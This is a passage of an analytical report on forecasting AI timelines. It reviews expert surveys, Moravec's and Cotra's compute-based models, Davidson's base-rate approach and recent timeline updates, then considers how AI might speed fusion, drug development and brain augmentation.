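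| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | 2050 | 25 years early |
| Build a website that takes payments | 2023 | 2028 | Early |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2023 | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write it up for a leading conference | 2023 | 2042 | Partly |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2016, 2023 | 2060, 2045 | About 34 and 19 years early |
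| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | 24 years early |

The mathematical results of 2026 account for the largest errors. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

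The milestone's exact wording matters here too, because AI had to choose from a list of long-standing problems and solve one "without more input from humans". Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis, so a strict judge might not count that proof. OpenAI's October results fit the wording better, since the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. The milestone about publishable theorems requires AI to think up the theorems as well as prove them, but people supplied OpenAI's problems.

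If an event has even odds of happening within 27 years and the same chance each year, the chance that it happens in the first three is about 7%. One such surprise is weak evidence against the 2023 respondents' forecasts, and the mathematical milestones are so closely related that they amount to roughly one error, though a very large one.

The respondents also misjudged the order in which machines would master different tasks. In 2023 they expected AI to wire a house five years before it proved publishable theorems and ten years before it solved a famous mathematical problem. In 2016 they expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before AI matched the best Putnam students. Their dates were too early for ordinary manual work by robots and too late for difficult symbolic work by AI. Shifting all the dates earlier or later would not correct this failure of discrimination, because the order would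 stay the same.

Some milestones can't be scored fairly because Grace and colleagues call a task feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. In 2019, Google DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the highest league of the video game StarCraft II, and the company then moved on to other work. AlphaStar never showed that it could beat the very best players half the time, as the milestone required, but perhaps it could have done so with another year's work. A defender of the laundry forecast could likewise argue that a laboratory could have met that milestone within a year if it had chosen to.

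High-level machine intelligence has not arrived. AI does much of the programming at leading laboratories, and OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. But high-level machine intelligence requires machines to do every task, including the work of plumbers and nurses, and to do it more cheaply than people. The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2027.

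### Who answers, and what they know

Only 15% of the researchers who received the 2023 survey answered it. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace 2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may have ignored the invitation. Grace's team tried to prevent this by describing the topic vaguely and paying $50 for about 16 minutes' work. They also compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely.

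These differences probably didn't change the result much, because citations and time in the field had no significant effect on the dates people gave. Region had more effect. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia were slightly underrepresented, and they expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others. But the checks can't rule out that people with unusual opinions were more willing to answer, whatever their job or country.

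Surveying a narrower group has a clearer effect on the forecasts. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. Respondents at the one conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates and were more certain of them. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reviewed early surveys and noted the same weakness in most of them: the participants either weren't mainly AI scientists or were enthusiasts for human-level AI.

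Even a perfectly representative sample of AI researchers might forecast AI poorly. They know how current systems work and what their colleagues are trying, but two of their past answers suggest that this knowledge is of limited use in forecasting. In 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to human-level machines. Cognitive science was the most popular choice, with 48%. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, which together produced today's systems, got 35 to 40% each. In 2023, when researchers named an occupation they expected to be among the last for machines to take over, the most common category was computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced fastest.

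Forecasters do better over short horizons. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored predictions made a year ahead and found that the median forecast was mostly close to the actual result on tests related to AI research. These forecasters don't represent the field, because they were largely junior AI professionals and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The superforecasters and specialists in the 2022 tournament both badly underestimated AI's progress over three years.

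### The panel of 2025 and 2026

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in its *FAQ* in October 2025, so the best-known figures for AI researchers are now three years old.

The main newer source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same people repeatedly over three years. This shows whether individuals have changed their minds, which separate surveys can't do. The panel includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, according to a summary of its launch by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists.

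In April and May 2026, the panel considered artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercial AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional better than 90% of their peers on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human work.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

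These dates leave out the 20% chance that it won't happen this century. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a rough overall forecast:

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Even odds overall therefore come in about 2057, not 2050. This is approximate, because it combines medians from two separate questions.

The panel gave a later date than the 2047 of the 2023 survey, which is odd because its standard is much easier to meet. That standard excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. The panel also answered after about two and a half more years of rapid progress. The later date may be partly because its members are different people, and partly because they were forecasting their colleagues' agreement rather than the arrival of the machine itself.

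Answers to questions of that kind are easy to misreport. In its first survey, the panel considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* objects that respondents could choose only among these three. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* point out that the institute had reported the answers as ordinary probabilities, when the experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid one. An expert could be certain of that figure and still think the rapid scenario had almost no chance of coming true. The institute corrected its wording.

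The panel's ratings of AI's importance have risen only a little. Among people who answered both surveys, the experts' average rating for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 in mid-2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. On this scale, 8 means a technology like electricity and 9 means one like agriculture. In the later survey, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave about 32%.

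The panel also forecast the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR, a group that tests AI systems, estimated this at an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a new Anthropic model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. All three groups answered before the mathematical results of October and November.

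## Model-based forecasts of AI, and what they imply for other technologies

AI researchers' survey answers moved by decades when the wording of the question changed. Some forecasters avoid this problem by calculating a date from the price of computing, or from how often comparable research has succeeded. They still have to make judgements, but a reader can see which assumption produces the date and check it later.

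### Moravec and the power of the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early calculation in *Mind Children* (1988). He compared the retina's work with that of robot-vision programs, scaled up to the whole brain, and estimated that a computer would need about 10 trillion operations a second to do the brain's work. If the trend in computing prices continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. He forecast machines with human-level intelligence in 2028, forty years ahead.

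The hardware forecast was right, if slightly cautious. In 2003, Virginia Tech built a supercomputer that performed 10 trillion operations a second and cost about $5 million. In 2020, Microsoft began selling a $499 games console that performs 12 trillion. The console reaches that speed only on work it can split into many parallel streams, such as neural networks.

The claim about ability is harder to grade, because the book's date for human-level machines, 2028, is still two years away. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a long attack on forecasts of this type, opens with an imaginary Moravec who projects human-level AI for around 2010. The forecast would plainly have failed if that were its date, but the book gives 2010 for the hardware. AI systems already beat most people at mathematics and programming, while robots remain far behind people at housework, so a strict judge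 will probably mark the forecast wrong in 2028 and a lenient one might not.

Moravec observed in the same book that computers can do well on intelligence tests or at checkers comparatively easily, but that it is very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Other researchers named this Moravec's paradox. The two halves came in the order this suggests, but the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2023 still expected the opposite.

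For well over a decade after 2003, laboratories had as much computing power as Moravec thought was needed to match a human brain, but they had nothing like a human mind to run on it. He had estimated the computation needed to run such a mind, and training one takes vastly more.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much it would cost to train a model that would be transformative once many copies were running, and when a developer could afford it.

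She started with the computation that training would take using the methods of 2020. She put the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times more again. The total is then

training computation = F × H × D,

where F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, H is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether the model is doing well, and D is how many such episodes it needs. D grows with the size of the model. With F at 10¹⁶, H at 30,000 seconds (about eight hours) and D at 2 × 10¹³, the answer is 6 × 10³³ operations. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had taken about 3 × 10²³, or 20 billion times less.

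Cotra was most uncertain about H. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback immediately, but one learning to run a research project might have to wait months. She therefore spread her probability over six "anchors", most of them based on the brain. The weights below are hers, and the medians come from a summary by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
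| Lifetime | AI learns about as efficiently as a person growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
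| None of these | Even evolution's total is too little | – | 10% |

Next she estimated how much computation developers could afford. She assumed that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. After that, the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years.

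A rough version for the medium-horizon anchor goes like this:

- In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Better algorithms since 2020 make them worth four times as many, or 1.6 × 10²⁷.
- Reaching 3 × 10³⁴ takes another 24 doublings.
- Cheaper computing gives 0.4 doublings a year, higher spending 0.5 and better algorithms 0.4, for a total of 1.3.
- 24 / 1.3 is about 18 or 19 years, which gives a date of about 2044.

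The full model, with all the anchors, gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

Two years later she moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She had decided that AI able to do most AI research would count as transformative, since it would soon help to build everything else, and that short-horizon training might produce it. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. In the rough version above, correcting that mistake brings the date forward by only two and a half years, because growth is so fast. For the same reason, correcting most mistakes about the brain would also move the date only slightly.

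A mistake about the growth rate affects the forecast much more, and Cotra made one. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says she was close on spending and computing prices but badly wrong on algorithms, the part she said she had researched least. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 30% a year. Later estimates for leading AI systems are closer to 200% a year. Effective computing power, which combines all these factors, grew 10.7-fold a year, while she had expected about 3.6-fold.

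A gap of twelve powers of ten takes 22 years to close at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Starting from 2020, the gap would close in 2042 at the slower rate and 2032 at the faster one. John Crox put the measured growth rates into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model and got 2030.

The growth rates behind the 2052 forecast were wrong, though it is too early to say whether the date itself was. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, had pointed out that Cotra used single values for some of these rates where she should have used ranges. This made her forecast overconfident, with less than a 10% chance given to dates that many forecasters now consider the most likely.

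Other critics objected to the whole approach. Yudkowsky thought that figures from biology said little about AI, because researchers would find methods that used computation quite differently. Astral Codex Ten reported no such break with the methods of 2020 as of early 2026. Yudkowsky also argued that AI would probably arrive before the 2050s by one route or another, and that prediction looks more accurate than Cotra's median. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the seemingly elaborate model depended on one or two weakly supported trends, such as algorithmic progress.

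*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* praised the report but pointed out that the anchors span more than 20 powers of ten, so they should hardly reduce anyone's uncertainty. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard and defended the model as a way to bound the date. The model supported the late limit better than the early one. Even a reader who doubted the brain comparison could see that the computation would probably become affordable this century, but the low probability for the early 2030s depended on the algorithm figure.

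Forecasters may disagree with a model's output even when it uses their own inputs, as the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when it uses their forecasts of computing prices and spending. When asked directly, the median superforecaster said 3.75%. The superforecasters must have rejected the model's biological anchors or never connected the two questions.

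### Davidson's base rate

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, set aside how AI works. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they knew only that researchers had been trying to build it since 1956 and had not succeeded. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any intellectual task as well and as cheaply as a person.

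The starting point is a rule from the mathematician Laplace, which puts the chance of success after n failures at 1/(n + 2). Applied to AI, it gives a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for an ambitious project. Davidson kept the form of the rule but let the forecaster choose the first-year chance, p:

chance of success next year = 1/(n + 1/p).

To choose p, he looked at roughly comparable cases. Eleven major scientific and technical goals had taken a median of 75 years. Inventions with an effect on work comparable to that expected from AGI had appeared less than once a century. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central estimate, and called all the arguments for these figures fairly weak.

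For the forty years from 2026, n is 70:

- The chance in the next year is 1/(70 + 300), or 0.27%.
- The chance over the next k years works out as k/(n + 1/p + k − 1), which is 40/409, or about 10%.
- With p at 1/100 the answer is 19%, and with p at 1/1000 it is 3.6%.

Seventy years of failure to build AGI have lowered the yearly chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/370. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely by 2066 therefore can't base that view on the failures so far, and must have believed from the start that AGI would take many centuries.

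Counting calendar years gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. Davidson also tried counting researchers' working years and growth in computation, both of which accumulate faster. His central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were 4% using calendar years, 8% using research effort and 15% using computation. His overall estimate was 8%, after allowing for a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible.

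The method deliberately leaves out how close AI is to the goal and how fast it is improving. It would give the same 10% if computers still couldn't hold a conversation. In 2021, Davidson listed this omission as a reason to think the near-term figures were too high, because AI systems were then far from AGI. By 2026, the omitted evidence gives strong reason to think they are too low. Fusion research also began in the 1950s, so the same inputs give a working fusion power plant about a 10% chance over forty years, although the two fields have progressed very differently. The formula is a reasonable starting point when the forecaster knows almost nothing else about a technology.

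### From 2027 to the 2040s and beyond

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its members considered that timeline fast but possible. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median forecast of 2028, and that others on the team had medians as late as the early 2030s.

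The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later and then earlier. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and they later raised that figure to about 75%.

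In November 2026 the group sharply revised its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Its members now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

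Their main evidence is an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Their own model, updated less than three months earlier, had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then tried several ways to extend the new trend:

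| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the old model's simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the methods use data from the same few months, and much of it comes from one company. The February date also relies on the most extreme runs of a model that had just failed. METR would not have been surprised by any overall pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so if AI's share is 80% throughout, AI could be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.2 to 2.4. Still, the group had published its forecast in advance and progress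 was faster than it predicted, which is a good reason to forecast an earlier date.

Others revised their dates in the same weeks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain.

Ege Erdil, an economist of AI, has been more cautious. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he estimated that AI able to do literally everything a remote worker does was about thirty years away. That forecast predates the acceleration that METR reported, so it does not reflect that evidence.

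Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect slow change. A Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and jobs groups them with "the patient", who doubt that AI will reliably complete many work tasks within five to ten years. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that inventing a method, building useful products from it and getting people to adopt them are separate stages, and that the later stages move only as fast as organisations and laws change. For example, factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors.

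The forecasts disagree partly because they are about different events. An AI company could replace its researchers in 2027 while most hospitals and building sites carried on much as before. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives even odds that AI smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields will arrive less than four years after AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs. In that case, superhuman AI would probably exist before businesses had finished adopting the earlier kind.

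The assumption that moves the dates most is whether AI research speeds itself up. Suppose the pace is now 1.7 times the historical one. The time left then depends on how much progress is still needed and on what happens to the pace:

| Progress still needed, at the historical pace | Pace stays at 1.7 | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 9 years | 2.8 years |
| 50 years | 29 years | 4.4 years |

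Whether full automation is 15 or 50 years of ordinary progress away hardly matters if the pace keeps doubling, but it is almost the only thing that matters if the pace stays level. Past data can't show which column is right, because AI has contributed noticeably to AI research for only a short time. The pace could level off if a shortage of computers for experiments limits progress. The need for these computers is also why making researchers 1.7 times as productive speeds up progress by much less than a factor of 1.7. In an earlier update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge a similar dispute over whether the length of task that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, and say that the answer can lead to vastly different forecasts.

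Forecasters also disagree about whether skill at programming and mathematics will carry over to other work. Moravec's paradox was one of the main disagreements in a debate Epoch AI recorded between Erdil and a colleague, Matthew Barnett, whose timelines differed by a factor of two or three. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra, now at METR, debates the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI could maintain and expand itself without people. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen. They differ over robots and over tacit knowledge, which workers pick up on the job and nobody writes down.

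### Would AI bring other breakthroughs forward?

If AI soon does most research, forecasts for every other technology may be too slow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue similarly that technology in general could advance by a century in a decade. They point out that the amount of research AI can do is growing hundreds of times faster than the human research workforce, so progress should accelerate greatly once AI does a large share of the work.

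Much of a project's time goes on other things, however. Cells have to grow, builders have to pour concrete, and patients in a trial have to live long enough for doctors to see what happens. If AI makes a share s of the work a times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project becomes

1 / (1 − s + s/a)

times faster. When half the time is thinking and AI does it ten times faster, the project speeds up 1.8-fold, and even instant thinking would only double the pace. Amodei's tenfold acceleration requires AI to do, or make unnecessary, at least 90% of the work.

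Amodei accepts that physical experiments and human institutions limit the pace, so he predicts a tenfold gain rather than a thousandfold one. He expects AI to get around part of the delay by choosing better experiments, running more of them at once and inventing better instruments. This is plausible, because one well-designed experiment can replace ten poor ones. The formula leaves this out if it holds the amount of laboratory work fixed.

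AI's measured effects have so far varied widely with the type of work. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves programs, made one important part of the training software for the company's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training overall by 1%. The same year, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement of their own speed is a reason to be careful with the staff reports in the AI Futures Project's table.

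METR's estimate for Anthropic in late 2026 is far more favourable, and AI has advanced even further in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and nobody has to build anything. AI research also runs mostly on computers, so neither field is much like medicine.

Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease, is a better guide to AI's effect on medicine. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. This work began in 2019 and took about 18 months, instead of the usual several years. In 2025, the company published results from a trial in 71 patients, with encouraging signs that the drug improved their breathing, but it still needed larger trials. AI had saved perhaps two or three years at the start of a process that commonly takes more than ten.

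Delays like these matter less over forty years than over ten. If AI designed an effective drug in 2035, ten years of trials and paperwork would delay it past 2040 but not past 2066. The case for slow progress is therefore strongest against forecasts for the 2030s. Against forecasts for the 2060s, it is strongest for technologies that need several slow steps in sequence.

### Fusion and brain augmentation

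Fusion has several such steps. AI can help with simulation, magnet design and plasma control, and in 2022 DeepMind and Swiss researchers used it to shape the plasma in a working tokamak. But engineers still have to solve the problems of materials and fuel supply, then build a plant, learn from its faults and build a cheaper one.

If a fusion machine first produces net electricity in 2030, the historical pace puts wide use of fusion between 2069 and 2085. If half of the intervening time is research and design, and AI makes that half ten times faster, wide use would come between 2051 and 2060. If AI can speed up only a quarter of the work by the same factor, the range is 2060 to 2073. Even under this more cautious assumption, fusion could be in wide use by the mid-2060s, provided the first machine works on time and the electricity is cheap enough to sell.

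AI may help fusion more through data centres' large demand for electricity than through research. In 2025, Google agreed to buy half the output of Commonwealth Fusion Systems' planned plant in Virginia. The American fusion programme of the 1970s lacked money of that kind. But AI should also improve solar panels and batteries, which would lower the price that fusion has to beat.

AI's effect on brain augmentation depends on the method and is smallest for embryo selection. AI could improve the genetic predictors and might help biologists make human eggs from stem cells, but it can't make children grow up faster.

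AI would help drug development more by improving the choice of which drugs to test than by speeding up discovery. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so tripling the success rate would help more than halving the time spent in the laboratory. Nobody yet knows what a drug would have to do in the brain to raise intelligence permanently. Powerful AI might find out, but companies would still have to show that healthy people could take the drug safely for years, and regulators normally approve drugs to treat illnesses.

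Better software could make brain implants more capable with the same electrodes, but surgery and long-term safety testing would still limit the pace of development. An implant that reads thoughts also needs recordings from many living brains, and researchers can collect those only as fast as people volunteer for surgery.

Whole-brain emulation stands to gain the most from AI. Much of its cost comes from correcting neuron maps, which AI has begun to take over from people. Scanning is slow, but a well-funded laboratory can run many microscopes at once. If AI made tracing almost free, Schons's optimistic date of the late 2040s for a human brain would look much more plausible. Experiments on how living brains form memories would still take days or weeks each, however quickly AI could analyze the results.
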